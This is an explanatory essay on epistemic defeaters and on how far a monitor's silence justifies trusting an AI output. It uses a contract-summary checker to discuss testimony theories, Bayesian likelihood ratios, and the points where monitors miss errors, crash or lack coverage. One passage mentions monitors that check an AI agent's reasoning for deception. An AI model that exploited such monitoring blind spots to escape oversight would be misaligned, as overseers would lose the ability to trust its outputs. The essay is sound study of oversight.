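# Epistemic defeaters and whether a monitor's silence justifies trust in an AI output

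## What is a defeater, and what does a monitor's flag do to a belief?

In epistemology, a defeater is something that reduces or removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. Learning that a witness was drunk, for example, is a defeater for a belief based on her testimony. An automated warning about an AI system's output can also be a defeater, because it gives whoever reads it a reason to stop believing the output. Often no warning appears, and it is then much less clear what a person may believe about the output.

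Suppose a company uses a language model to summarise its contracts. A second program checks each summary against the contract for factual errors and puts a warning beside the summary when it finds one. A manager who has no time to read the contracts reads in a summary that the company may cancel early without a fee. There is no warning beside the summary, and she believes it. The second program is a monitor, meaning an automated process that inspects another system's output, or how that output was produced, for a stated kind of fault. Its warning is a flag. Its silence is the absence of a flag when the reader believes the monitor inspected the output.

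To see what silence might do for the manager's belief, it helps to know what a flag would have done to it.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

A belief is justified when the believer has good enough grounds for it. Justified beliefs can be false, and new information can remove their justification. In *The Structure of Defeat*, Graham and Lyons give the example of an object that looks red, which normally justifies the belief that it is red. If the observer then learns that red light is shining on it, and learns nothing further, she loses that justification. She may still have prima facie justification, which is justification before considering defeaters such as the information about the light. But she lacks ultima facie justification, which is the justification that remains after considering them.

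The idea came into philosophy from law. A contract with an offer, acceptance and consideration is normally valid, but fraud or incapacity can void it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called rules with such exceptions "defeasible". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Roderick Chisholm then applied the idea to the senses. On his account, if things look red to someone, she may presume that something red is there, unless she learns that all the light around her is red.

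The standard classification of defeaters comes from the American philosopher John Pollock. His *Justification and Defeat* (1994) defines a prima facie reason as one that creates a presumption in favour of a conclusion. Where P is a prima facie reason for Q, a rebutting defeater is a reason for denying Q. An undercutting defeater attacks the connection between P and Q by giving a reason to think that P might well be true even if Q were false. The red light is an undercutting defeater. Red things also look red under it, so it is no reason to think that the object has some other colour, but it stops the object's look from being a good guide to its colour.

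Kotzen, a philosopher whose definitions the design literature has borrowed, uses probabilities to make the difference more precise. He writes H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence, D for the defeater and K for background knowledge. D is a rebutting defeater (he says "opposing") when p(H | E & D) < p(H | E) and also p(H | D) < p(H). D is an undercutting defeater when adding D to K makes E confirm H less strongly. His preferred measure of confirmation is the logarithm of p(E | H & K) / p(E | not-H & K). Suppose that in ordinary light 95 per cent of red objects look red and 5 per cent of other objects do. The ratio is 19, so looking red is strong evidence that an object is red. Now suppose that under red light 95 per cent of the other objects look red as well. The ratio falls to 1 and its logarithm to 0, so looking red is no longer evidence either way. The light does not by itself change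 the probability that the object is red, so it is an undercutting defeater but not a rebutting one.

Pollock's later formulation, written with Joseph Cruz, defines defeaters as mental states. Suppose one of a person's mental states is a reason to believe something. Another state defeats that reason if she could be in both states at once and the two together would not be a reason to believe it. On this definition, a fact that nobody has noticed defeats no one's justification. Graham and Lyons object that the definition leaves no room for partial defeat, in which a reason weakens justification without destroying it. In their simpler definition, a rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the belief is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to believe that one's reasons for the belief are inadequate. McGrath's *Undercutting Defeat* also counts a reduction in support as defeat.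 A definition that allows partial defeat is the useful one for monitors, since a flag from a program with many false alarms should lower confidence somewhat but seldom eliminate it.

Defeaters can also be defeated. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, imagines someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells him that not all swans are white, which rebuts the conclusion. Then Simon, whom he regards as very reliable, tells him that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts the inference from Herbert's testimony without showing that Herbert's claim is false, since Herbert might have been right by accident. The observed swans then justify the original conclusion again.

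### What a flag does to the manager's belief

Suppose now that the monitor had flagged the summary. If the flag reads "clause 4 says the opposite", it rebuts the manager's belief that cancellation is free, because it is a reason to think that the company would have to pay a fee. If it reads "this input is unlike the training data", it undercuts the belief, because it removes her reason for holding it without giving her any reason to think that cancellation costs something. The sensible response is then to suspend judgement until somebody has read clause 4.

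A rebutting flag may also leave the manager suspending judgement, because rebutting defeat, as Pollock points out, is symmetrical. The flag is a reason against the summary, and the summary is equally a reason against the flag. He compares this to two equally reliable people, one of whom reports that it is raining while the other denies it. Someone with no other evidence should believe neither. So if the manager has equal reason to trust the summariser and the checker, the flag "clause 4 says the opposite" leaves her without a view. Only a checker that is more trustworthy than the summariser on this point can move her to the opposite belief. Undercutting is not symmetrical in this way, because a summary of clause 4 is no evidence about whether the contract resembles the training data.

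A single flag can be both a rebutting and an undercutting defeater. The flag "Clause 4 says the opposite" rebuts the sentence about cancellation. It also partially undercuts the manager's reason to believe the sentences about delivery and liability, because a model that misread one clause may have misread others.

A defeater has much the same effect whether it arrives before or after the belief is formed. The survey article *Defeaters* describes a man who hears pattering on his window, sees drops on the glass and believes that it is raining, until his wife tells him that a neighbour is spraying the house with a hose. If she had told him beforehand, the drops would never have justified the belief. A flag that appears with a summary prevents justification in the same way, because the manager has not yet formed the belief that the flag counts against.

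A flag can itself be defeated. If the manager learns that the checker compared the summary with an outdated draft of the contract, she has an undercutting defeater for the flag, as Simon's hearer had for Herbert's testimony. Her original justification returns, but it is no stronger than it would have been without the flag.

### Systems that supply defeaters

*Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) proposes building such warnings into automated systems and calls them defeaters, as philosophers do. The paper starts from the problem of epistemic dependence. A user is epistemically dependent on a system when it is difficult for her to verify its outputs independently, which causes trouble exactly when the system is wrong. Transparency about how the system works does not remove the dependence. A user may fully understand that an algorithm flips a coin between two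 answers and still be unable to tell which answer is right.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp base their remedy on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which designers list the ways a product can fail, with the likelihood and consequences of each, and plan against them. They name five sources of wrong outputs and ask what information would alert a user to each.

| Source of error | Example of an undercutting defeater | Example of a rebutting defeater |
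|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy: the system is right most of the time | A map of influential pixels shows that the label "cat" rested mainly on grass | A separate program detects barking on the same video clip |
| Covariate shift: the inputs now differ from the training data | A signal that this input is an outlier | A job seeker qualifies for a support scheme newer than the employability model |
| Missing features: the system lacks relevant information | None given | The job seeker has coding skills that the model does not take into account |
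| Bias | None given | The system recommended a man with the same qualifications as the woman it rejected |
| Spurious correlation: a pattern in the data with no causal basis | Research finds no link between facial features and criminality | None given |

For the last row, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp know of no readily available tool that detects spurious correlations. They advise designers to consult the scientific literature before building the system.

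The row on bias needs a qualification, because the paper also counts the result of one bias test as a rebutting defeater. In that test, a program changes a protected trait, such as nationality, and finds that the verdict changes too. By Pollock's definition, this result looks more like an undercutting defeater, because it shows that the verdict of "possible fraudster" rested on something irrelevant but gives no evidence that the applicant is honest.

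Some experiments support parts of the scheme. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite one in which outlier warnings helped people make better decisions, and another in which counterfactual tests helped them notice bias. Their main case applies the scheme in hindsight. From 2013 the Dutch tax agency used an algorithm to identify potentially fraudulent benefit applications, and it wrongly picked out many people with dual nationality. The affair contributed to the fall of the Dutch cabinet in 2021. At the first stage of review, officials saw only whether an application was labelled suspicious, with no evidence for the label. The agency could have told them, for example, that an applicant had been registered at the stated address and had paid taxes for several years. It is uncertain how much this would have helped, because defeaters take time to read and conflicting evidence may lead officials to worse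 decisions in some cases. To limit the load, the paper suggests showing the features behind a decision mainly for applications already labelled suspicious. Officials would then get no warning about an application that the algorithm had wrongly cleared.

Together, these tools are a fair list of the existing monitors for AI outputs. Some estimate how uncertain a model is about its answer, and become monitors once someone sets the level of uncertainty that triggers a flag. Outlier detectors compare an input with the training data. Counterfactual tests rerun a decision with one trait changed. Other monitors, such as the barking detector and the contract checker, examine the same material by a separate route. Developers of language models also run classifiers that look for dangerous or abusive content, and programs that check an AI agent's written reasoning or actions for signs of deception.

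Each of these monitors detects a different kind of fault. An outlier detector will not flag an ordinary contract that the model has misread. The contract checker will not flag an unlawful clause that the summary reports correctly, and if it tests only the statements in the summary, it will also pass a summary that omits the cancellation fee. A monitor's coverage is the range of faults and inputs that it is meant and able to detect. Its silence gives the manager no information about faults outside that coverage.

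### When no flag appears

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp write almost entirely about defeaters that are found. They briefly suggest that it might be equally helpful to tell users that no defeaters have been found. They credit this idea and the term "confirmers" to Klein (2014), but do not examine it. A confirmer, as they describe it, is information that the system is reliable in this case and that other sources lead to the same conclusion, which is more than a user learns from a search that found no defeaters. A message such as "checked, no errors found" is also more informative than silence, because a monitor that has crashed does not send it.

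People still rely on silence alone. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, use the term "weak automation bias" for following a system's cues, or its silence, without consulting accessible evidence to the contrary. Defeaters are one of the two remedies they discuss, but that leaves open what a user should conclude when a system designed to supply defeaters has supplied none.

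The manager could easily confuse three claims: that no defeater exists, that the monitor found none, and that nobody showed her one. A fact can be a defeater even if nobody has noticed it. *Defeaters* calls such facts propositional defeaters and distinguishes them from defeaters that are states of the believer's mind. It illustrates propositional defeaters with Alvin Goldman's story of Henry, who looks at a real barn in a town full of papier-mâché imitations. Henry has no reason for suspicion, so his belief is justified, but he does not know that he is looking at a barn, because he was merely lucky in where he looked. The manager would be in Henry's position if the model misread nearly every contract from this supplier but happened to get this one right. Her belief would be true and justified but not knowledge, and a checker that compares only this summary with this contract would find no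 error.

A monitor's report that it found nothing is only as reliable as its search. If the manager simply saw no flag, that is even weaker evidence, because the monitor may not have run, or it may have found something that fell below the threshold for a warning. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp note that every designer has to set such a threshold, probably according to the stakes.

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane, killing 290 people. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, drawing on Rochlin's 1991 study, report that the ship's system at first correctly identified the plane as civilian. The second identification came back as military because the operator had forgotten to reset the system's range, and it picked up a stationary aircraft at a nearby Iranian base. Two rebutting defeaters were available on the ship. The commercial flight log listed the departure,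 but the ship's sharp turns threw the papers about, and four time zones confused the man checking the schedule. The ship's systems also tracked that the plane was climbing, where an attacker would have been descending, but displayed this on screens far from the ones that showed its path. The range that nobody had reset was an undercutting defeater, but the crew received no message about it. The people who decided to fire took in none of these defeaters. Some philosophers would say that the crew had a normative defeater, one that a believer does not have in view but should have, though authors define that term in two different ways.

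Even if the monitor has run, searched and reported faithfully, its silence could play more than one role in the manager's reasoning. It might leave her justification unchanged. In that case, she had some reason to trust the summary before she thought about the monitor, perhaps because the model has served the company well, and the silence neither removes that reason nor adds to it. *Defeaters* reports that the philosopher Robert Audi calls this kind of relation negative dependence, in which a belief would lose its justification if a defeater arose but does not get its justification from the absence of one.

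Silence might instead give the manager more reason to believe the summary than she had before the check. This requires more of the monitor. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp mention a standard from the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, on which data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis would probably have done worse on the test had it been false. They apply it to the main system's output, but it applies equally to a silent monitor. Passing the check supports the summary only if the checker would probably have flagged it had it been wrong.

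Silence might also remove an earlier doubt. Suppose a colleague has warned the manager that this model often garbles cancellation clauses. The warning is an undercutting defeater for her belief. If she knows that the checker tests cancellation clauses and is good at it, its silence can defeat the warning and restore the justification she had. *Defeaters* has a parallel case, in which someone learns that blue light is falling on the widgets in a factory, carries one out of the light, and sees that it is blue. He still rightly believes that the light is blue, but the light no longer gives him a reason to doubt that widget's color. Similarly, the manager can still believe that the model is bad at cancellation clauses while accepting what it wrote about this one. But the checker has to test for the particular fault she was worried about. If it compares only names and dates, its silence doesn't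 weaken her colleague's warning.

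## May an output be believed by default when nothing speaks against it?

The manager who reads an unflagged summary is in a similar position to someone who asks a stranger for directions. She understands the answer, has not checked it, and has no particular reason to doubt it. Philosophers who study testimony, which here means anything one person tells another, disagree about whether that is enough to justify belief. If it is, a monitor's silence adds little, because the manager was already entitled to believe the summary. If she must also be alert for signs of error, the silence matters much more, because the monitor may be her only means of noticing them.

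### Burge's default and Fricker's objection

The philosopher Tyler Burge defends the more permissive view. Under his Acceptance Principle (1993), a person is entitled to accept anything she understands that is presented to her as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. For Burge, an entitlement is a right to hold a belief even if the believer cannot state the grounds for it. According to Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, Burge thinks that only reasons available to the hearer can override this entitlement. She does not have to look for defeaters or rule them out in advance.

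Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs Burge's argument for the principle in two steps. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because expressing a thought takes beliefs, intentions and reasons. A rational source is in turn a sign of truth, because rational beings have mostly true beliefs and do not make assertions on matters they know nothing about. One objection is that rational people sometimes lie. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of personal interest. A liar therefore falls short of full rationality, and a hearer may presume that a speaker is not lying unless something suggests otherwise.

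Graham accepts the principle for the sake of argument but doubts that reason alone can support it. People learned much of what they report by seeing or hearing it, and Burge later gave up the claim that perception is reliable by nature. If perception is reliable only as a matter of fact, so are reports based on it. A right to believe reports that rests on facts about human speakers may not extend to other sources, such as AI systems.

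Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, rejects any general right to believe speakers without assessing them, calling it "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". On her account, a statement is trustworthy if the speaker is sincere and competent on the matter, and the hearer has to monitor for both. The hearer must be disposed to notice any signs of untrustworthiness and respond appropriately, but she need not investigate every speaker. Much of this monitoring happens unconsciously, and she may be unable to list the cues she relied on, but she must at least know that she can tell whether a speaker is trustworthy.

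Fricker also allows some defaults, but only for a hearer who is monitoring the speaker. The hearer may assume that the speaker is sincere if she notices no sign of duplicity. She may assume competence on subjects that people are nearly always right about, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. On other subjects, she needs to know something about the speaker's abilities. The cancellation terms of a commercial contract are probably among these other subjects, so by Fricker's standard the manager would need some evidence of the writer's competence even if a human colleague had written the summary.

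### Polyanna

Sanford Goldberg, another philosopher of testimony, imagines a woman called Polyanna who believes whatever anyone tells her. It never occurs to her that a speaker could be dishonest or mistaken. Suppose Erika tells her something that there is no good reason to doubt. By Burge's principle, Polyanna is entitled to believe Erika. Goldberg thinks she is not justified, because she would have believed Erika even if there had been excellent reasons for doubt.

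Goldberg therefore sets two conditions for justified acceptance, which Grodniewicz quotes in *Effective filtering*. There must be no undefeated good reasons against the testimony, including reasons that the hearer should have had. And the process that led her to accept it must have "counterfactual sensitivity" to defeaters, meaning that it would have responded if there had been any. Goldberg requires her to be on the lookout for defeaters, but not to actively search for them. An unconscious process that compares what she hears with what she already believes might be enough.

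The second condition is about what would have happened in other circumstances, so two hearers can differ in justification even though they heard the same true statement and neither noticed anything wrong. A manager who would still believe the summary if the checker put a warning beside it is like Polyanna. When no warning appears, she forms the same belief as a more careful manager.

### Is monitoring redundant?

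Herbert argues against one popular reason for requiring monitoring, which is that accepting testimony would be unreliable without it. Reliabilists who require monitoring have to make this claim, because they think a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs.

1. Whether a process is reliable depends on its environment. Eyesight, for example, is reliable in daylight but not in thick fog.
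2. Social norms make honesty common. Liars risk resentment, disapproval and loss of standing, and most people have internalised the norm, so they feel guilty about lying even when nobody will find out.
3. If most statements are true, a hearer who accepts every statement will form mostly true beliefs.
4. Accepting everything is then already a reliable process, and monitoring is not needed to make it one.

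He compares this to drawing marbles from a jar of 90 red ones and 10 blue ones. Someone who inspects each marble first will tend to pick red ones, but so will someone wearing a blindfold.

Herbert's second argument draws on experiments on lie detection. In a typical experiment, people watch short videos of strangers, half of whom are lying, and judge who is telling the truth. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. In a meta-analysis of 384 research samples, Bond and DePaulo (2006) found accuracy within a few points of that, even for professionals and for people judging someone they had known for a long time.

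Defenders of monitoring could reply that lies are less common outside the laboratory. Levine and colleagues (1999) tested how the share of lies affects people's accuracy in judging statements. They had two students record six true and six deceptive statements, then deleted some to make sequences in which 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the statements were honest. Overall accuracy was higher when more of the statements were honest, because people tend to judge statements true. But someone who believes everything would also be right more often. Herbert, following the philosopher Kourken Michaelian, concludes that if honesty is common enough for monitoring to be reliable, blind trust is reliable too.

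A hypothetical example shows how much this conclusion depends on people being bad at detecting lies. Suppose a hearer correctly judges 70 per cent of true statements and 40 per cent of lies. If half of the statements are lies, her accuracy is 55 per cent, close to the experimental results.

| Share of statements that are honest | Share of accepted statements that are true: blind trust | Weak monitoring (recognises 70% of truths, 40% of lies) | Strong monitoring (recognises 95% of both) |
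|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 78% | 98% |
| 25% | 25% | 28% | 86% |

Weak monitoring is hardly better than blind trust in either environment. Strong monitoring is reliable even where most statements are false and blind trust fails badly. So Herbert's second argument works against human lie detection but not against an automated checker that is good at its task. The experiments also tested judgements based on cues such as fidgeting and tone of voice. Herbert concedes that the experiments may show nothing about checking a statement for consistency with other information, which is closer to what the contract checker does.

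His first argument still holds, since blind trust is reliable wherever truth is common enough. Herbert grants for the sake of argument that monitoring makes a reliable process even more reliable, but denies that this makes monitoring necessary. If Katya tells Fatima that she ate pasta three nights ago, it would be safer for Fatima to check Katya's food diary too. But if Katya remembers correctly, Fatima knows what Katya ate without opening the diary.

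The reliabilist would have to say that only the most reliable available process can justify a belief in order to make monitoring necessary. Herbert points out that in a world where every process is bad, this would allow the least bad one to justify beliefs, even if it was right only 5 per cent of the time. So he considers a stricter version, in which the process must also be reliable. He objects to it with an example in which shops start selling spectacles that make vision more accurate than ordinary eyesight. The stricter version implies that people who do not wear them no longer know what they see, although their eyes are as good as before. Herbert finds this unacceptable, and compares it to saying that nobody can know the result of mental arithmetic now that most people carry a calculator.

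The example is convincing about eyesight, and it suggests that having a checker available does not by itself make it wrong to believe unchecked summaries. But it assumes that eyesight is reliable enough on its own. If a summariser is not reliable enough on its own, the manager without a checker is more like someone with poor eyesight who has left her glasses at home.

Herbert's argument implies that if Polyanna lives among honest people, a reliabilist has no reason to deny that she gains knowledge from them, and he accepts this. Anyone who still denies that she gains knowledge must appeal to something other than reliability, such as rationality or intellectual virtue.

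Grodniewicz's work suggests a further reason why Polyanna's community may still need monitors. He agrees that hearers are poor at catching an individual lie as they hear it, with an average accuracy of about 54 per cent. Fricker has replied that people may do better in their usual surroundings than in a laboratory, but Grodniewicz cites studies of couples, friends and families in which accuracy was sometimes lower than between strangers and never above 65 per cent. He thinks monitoring works by deterrence instead, because some hearers sometimes catch a lie, and that risk keeps speakers mostly honest. If he is right, Polyanna can do without monitoring only because other people do it.

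### Do these grounds hold for a language model?

Burge's argument does not exclude machines in principle, because on Graham's account it applies to any rational source, including a Martian or "an intelligent blob". *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) distinguishes two default entitlements in the argument, one to rely on one's own understanding and one to rely on the rationality of the source. The manager can certainly rely on her understanding of the summary. It is less clear that she can presume the summariser is a rational source, because for Burge such a source has beliefs and intentions and interacts with the world. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, reports that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs and communicative intentions as humans do. It leaves that dispute open and focuses on what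 the systems do.

Even if a model is rational in some sense, the intelligibility of what it writes is weaker evidence of truth than it would be for a person. Burge relies on the idea that a rational speaker would not make assertions about matters on which she is not competent. A language model can write fluently about a clause it has misread, so a fluent summary is not much evidence of competence. The people who wrote the model's training text had not read this contract, so their rationality gives little reason to believe the summary, though it may explain why the model's sentences are intelligible.

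On Graham's reading of Burge, a hearer keeps her entitlement in abnormal conditions as long as she is functioning normally and has no reason to think the conditions are abnormal. This has the odd consequence that a reader who mistakes the summary for a lawyer's work might keep an entitlement that the manager loses because she knows a program wrote it.

Herbert's ground is harder to transfer to AI outputs because his norms work through guilt, resentment and the fear of sanctions. *AI assertion* argues that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and must be open to sanction by those it interacts with. Language models that have had only their initial training on large amounts of text already fail the first requirement. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating a chatbot as a proxy for someone else does not settle who is responsible to the user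 for what it tells her. It concludes that either chatbots do not really speak or our notion of responsibility has to become broader. The manager can complain to the developer, who may retrain the model, but this is quite different from a speaker telling the truth because she would be ashamed to lie.

Herbert's conclusion might still hold for a model, because a reliabilist cares only about the share of true outputs, not about what makes them true. If a model summarises 98 per cent of cancellation clauses correctly, accepting its summaries of them is a reliable process. Herbert uses norms of honesty as evidence that human statements are mostly true, but for a model the evidence would have to come from tests on similar contracts. Without such evidence, the manager may be using a reliable process, but neither she nor her company has good reason to think so.

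### Testimony, instrument reading or expert advice

Philosophers have also asked whether testimony is the right comparison. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) argues that language models are not cooperative speakers. A cooperative speaker cares about getting things right for her listener, which is a form of respect that we ought to return. Almotahari thinks we do not owe language models this respect, and infers that they are not showing it to us. If so, a common reason for taking people at their word does not apply to models. Their outputs may still be true, but a reader needs some other reason to believe them. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) surveys how people judge more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new challenge.

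Mallory (2025) instead treats a model as an instrument, in a chapter called *Large Language models are stochastic measuring devices*, where "stochastic" means that chance plays a part in the output. People trust a thermometer because someone has compared its readings with known temperatures, not because they think it is sincere. On this account, the manager's belief would depend on how the summariser had performed on contracts whose terms people had already checked, and a monitor would be like the fault light on a gauge. The comparison fits a reliabilist view that Marchal and colleagues mention, on which a system can give justified outputs without understanding truth if it tracks the truth reliably. But a thermometer measures one quantity, whereas a language model answers many kinds of questions, so a good record on delivery dates is only weak evidence about cancellation fees.

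Others compare AI outputs to expert advice. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems are epistemic authorities, meaning that they are much better placed than the user to find the truth in some domain. According to preemptionism, the user should replace her own reasons with such an authority's verdict, since mixing in her less reliable judgement would make her less accurate. Lange thinks this is too risky with AI systems. They give few of the signs, such as hesitation and self-doubt, by which people notice that an expert is out of her depth, and their good record may lead users to assume that they have considered everything.

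He proposes instead that the user treat the output as one strong reason among others. She should defer to the system by default, but withhold or revisit that deference in any of four situations:

- The question is outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or makes recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
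- She has independent reasons that the system has plausibly not considered.

The first two situations give the manager undercutting defeaters, the third gives her a rebutting one, and the fourth could give her either. Suppose she remembers that this supplier has always charged a cancellation fee. Under preemptionism, she should disregard this memory if the summariser is an authority on contracts. On Lange's view, the memory counts against the summary, and she should look at clause 4.

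Lange's default is much narrower than Burge's, because it applies only to systems with an established advantage over the user. Marchal and colleagues similarly want trust in AI systems to rest on properties that people can verify, including demonstrable competence. The instrument account requires evidence of the same kind. None of these accounts gives the manager a right to believe an untested summariser merely because there is no apparent reason to doubt its output.

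### Can a program do the monitoring for the hearer?

If the manager has to monitor, it is unclear whether the checker can do it for her. Goldberg requires the process that leads to acceptance to be sensitive, and this process need not lie wholly inside the hearer's head. He has argued that some people gain knowledge from testimony through processes that include activities others perform for them. A program could plausibly perform such an activity. The manager's belief would then come from a process made up of the summariser, the checker, the screen that displays warnings, and the manager herself.

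This larger process has the sensitivity Goldberg wants only if every part after the summariser works. If the summary were wrong, the checker would have to detect the error and raise a flag, the flag would have to reach the manager, and she would have to stop believing the summary or at least look into it.

The checker also cannot do all of the monitoring. Herbert distinguishes monitoring the world, such as noticing a speaker's tone of voice, from monitoring one's own mind, such as noticing that a statement conflicts with what one already believes. A program can compare a summary with a contract, but only the manager can notice a conflict with her memory of earlier dealings with the supplier, because the program has no access to it. Grodniewicz describes evidence that people do some of this monitoring as they read. They tend to reject sentences that clearly contradict what they know, such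 as "soft soap is edible", but accept much else before they consider how credible the source is. They would probably accept a wrong but plausible sentence about a cancellation fee, and the manager most needs the checker for errors of this sort.

Fricker would ask for more than a working checker. She thinks a hearer must be able to defend her belief, although the defence can be as simple as saying that she can tell when someone is insincere. By analogy, the manager would need to know that a checker had examined the summary and can detect errors of this kind. If the company had installed the checker without telling her, her belief might satisfy Goldberg's condition but not Fricker's.

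### What silence has to do on each view

Suppose a manager at another company uses the same summariser and checker, but her checker crashed last week and she has no reason to suspect it. Both managers read the same correct summary and see no flag.

If belief is the default and that default covers this summariser, both managers are justified, because neither has an available reason to doubt the summary. The checker's silence doesn't need to support the summary, as long as it gives them no reason to doubt it. The crash would matter if the second manager learned of it and had been relying on the checker's silence to answer a colleague's warning, since a crashed program is silent whatever the clause says.

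If justification requires monitoring, the second manager is not justified unless she would have noticed an error in some other way. She gets the same silence as the first manager, but from a program that could not have detected anything. Herbert would reply that her belief may still come from a reliable process, provided that the summariser is accurate enough without a checker. A company that agrees with him has to find out how often its summariser is wrong, and one that agrees with Fricker or Goldberg also has to find out whether its checker would have noticed an error.

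## How much evidence does a monitor's silence provide?

Suppose the company's lawyers compare 1,000 summaries with the contracts, including summaries that the checker did not flag, and find that 50 are wrong. The checker had flagged 40 of these 50, along with 95 of the 950 correct summaries.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Right | 95 | 855 | 950 |
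| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Before the manager checks for a warning, each of these summaries has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. If there is no warning, the chance falls to about 1.2 per cent, because 10 of the 865 unflagged summaries are wrong. Silence therefore reduces the risk by roughly three quarters. Still, most of her confidence comes from the summariser, which was right 95 per cent of the time before anything checked it. A flag would have raised the chance of an error to about 30 per cent (40 of 135), a much bigger change, although the summary would probably still be right.

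### Bayes' theorem applied to silence

These figures are an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The theorem is easiest to use with odds. In the lawyers' sample, the odds that a summary is right are 950 to 50, or 19 to 1. Learning that the checker was silent multiplies these odds by

p(silence | the summary is right) / p(silence | the summary is wrong).

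The checker is silent on 90 per cent of the right summaries and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio for silence is 4.5. Silence therefore raises the odds that a summary is right from 19:1 to 85.5:1, which means about 1 error in every 87 summaries on which the checker is silent.

Silence supports a summary only if the likelihood ratio is above 1. A checker that flags 5 of the 50 wrong summaries and 95 of the 950 right ones produces 100 warnings, but it flags 10 per cent of each group, so its silence leaves the chance of error unchanged at 5 per cent. A checker with the same false alarms that caught 10 of the 50 errors would have a ratio of 1.125, and its silence would lower the chance of error only to about 4.5 per cent.

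For someone relying on silence, misses matter more than false alarms. If the original checker raised no false alarms, an unflagged summary would still have a 1.0 per cent chance of being wrong. If it kept its false alarms but missed 5 errors instead of 10, the chance would be about 0.6 per cent. When a company raises the threshold for a warning so that its staff see fewer false alarms, the checker will usually miss more errors too, which makes its silence weaker evidence.

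The likelihood ratio is useful even if nobody knows exactly how often the summariser is wrong. As long as errors are rare, silence from the original checker divides the risk of error by about 4.5, for example from 5 per cent to 1.2 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. But if the summariser were wrong half the time, an unflagged summary would still have an 18 per cent chance of being wrong.

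### Absence of evidence

Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, used the popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to answer critics of the Iraq war who pointed out that there was no evidence of weapons of mass destruction. In *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) are inclined to think that he was not entitled to this reply.

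The philosopher of science Elliott Sober tests the slogan with likelihoods. He holds that an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. The slogan is often false by this test. A checker that is more likely to flag a wrong summary than a right one is also more likely to stay silent on a right summary than on a wrong one. So anyone who counts its flags as evidence of error must also count its silence as at least some evidence against error.

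The evidence may be very weak, though. Sober's main example is the search for fossils of a form intermediate between two living species. In a simplified version, suppose that such intermediates existed if and only if the species share an ancestor, and that if they did exist, there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody has found a fossil of one. Finding none is then certain if there was no common ancestor and 99 per cent likely if there was. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so the lack of a fossil is only very slight evidence against common ancestry.

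Another of his examples goes back to the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone fishes in a lake with a net and catches only large fish. If the holes in the net are so wide that small fish swim through, the catch does not favour the hypothesis that all the fish in the lake are large over the hypothesis that only half of them are, because the net would catch only large fish either way. Similarly, if a manager is worried about the cancellation clause, a checker that compares only names and dates will be silent about that clause whether the summary is right or wrong.

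In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to a probabilistic view on which absence of evidence counts only when finding evidence was highly expected. He points out that scientists who study the distant past often appeal to missing evidence, although they would not usually have expected to find any. He argues that such appeals are warranted on pragmatic grounds, because they help researchers investigate the auxiliary hypotheses on which the main hypothesis depends.

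The objection is weaker against the likelihood rule, which gives some weight to missing evidence even if finding it was unlikely. But Brewer's proposal fits the manager's situation in one respect, because the inference from silence depends on auxiliary hypotheses about the checker, such as that it ran and had the right version of the contract. She can often investigate these more easily than the contract itself.

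### Goldberg on missing news

People make the same inference about news. Someone who has not heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can safely believe that it is still standing. Sanford Goldberg, the philosopher who devised the Polyanna example, has written about this inference at length, including in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). In *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, Gerken (2012) quotes a definition of the inference in which a person considers whether p and comes to believe that p is false because "if p were true one would have heard about it by now".

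Goldberg calls this the "no news shortcut" in an article for the Illinois Times and gives an example of it failing. When he told a friend that extreme global poverty had fallen greatly over two decades, the friend confidently denied it, saying he would have heard. The fall was real but had received little coverage. Goldberg thinks the shortcut is especially risky for local news, because many local outlets have closed and people still assume that somebody is covering their town. Someone who takes the shortcut when nobody is covering the subject keeps whatever beliefs he had before.

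The shortcut can also lead people to reject good evidence. Goldberg gives the example of a devoted Fox News viewer who dismisses reliable reports on climate change because he has not seen them on Fox.

Goldberg's *Relying on Others* (2010) gives five conditions for the inference. Pedersen and Kallestrup list his labels for them, and each condition has a counterpart for the checker.

| Goldberg's condition | For news | For the contract checker |
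|---|---|---|
| Source existence | Some outlet covers the subject | A checker is installed and running |
| Reliable coverage | The outlet would find out and report it | The checker tests cancellation clauses and detects most errors in them |
| Sufficient interval | Enough time has passed for a report | The check has finished when the manager reads the summary |
| Silence | The person has come across no report | There is no warning beside the summary |
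| Receptivity | The person would have come across a report | A warning would have reached her screen, and she would have noticed it |

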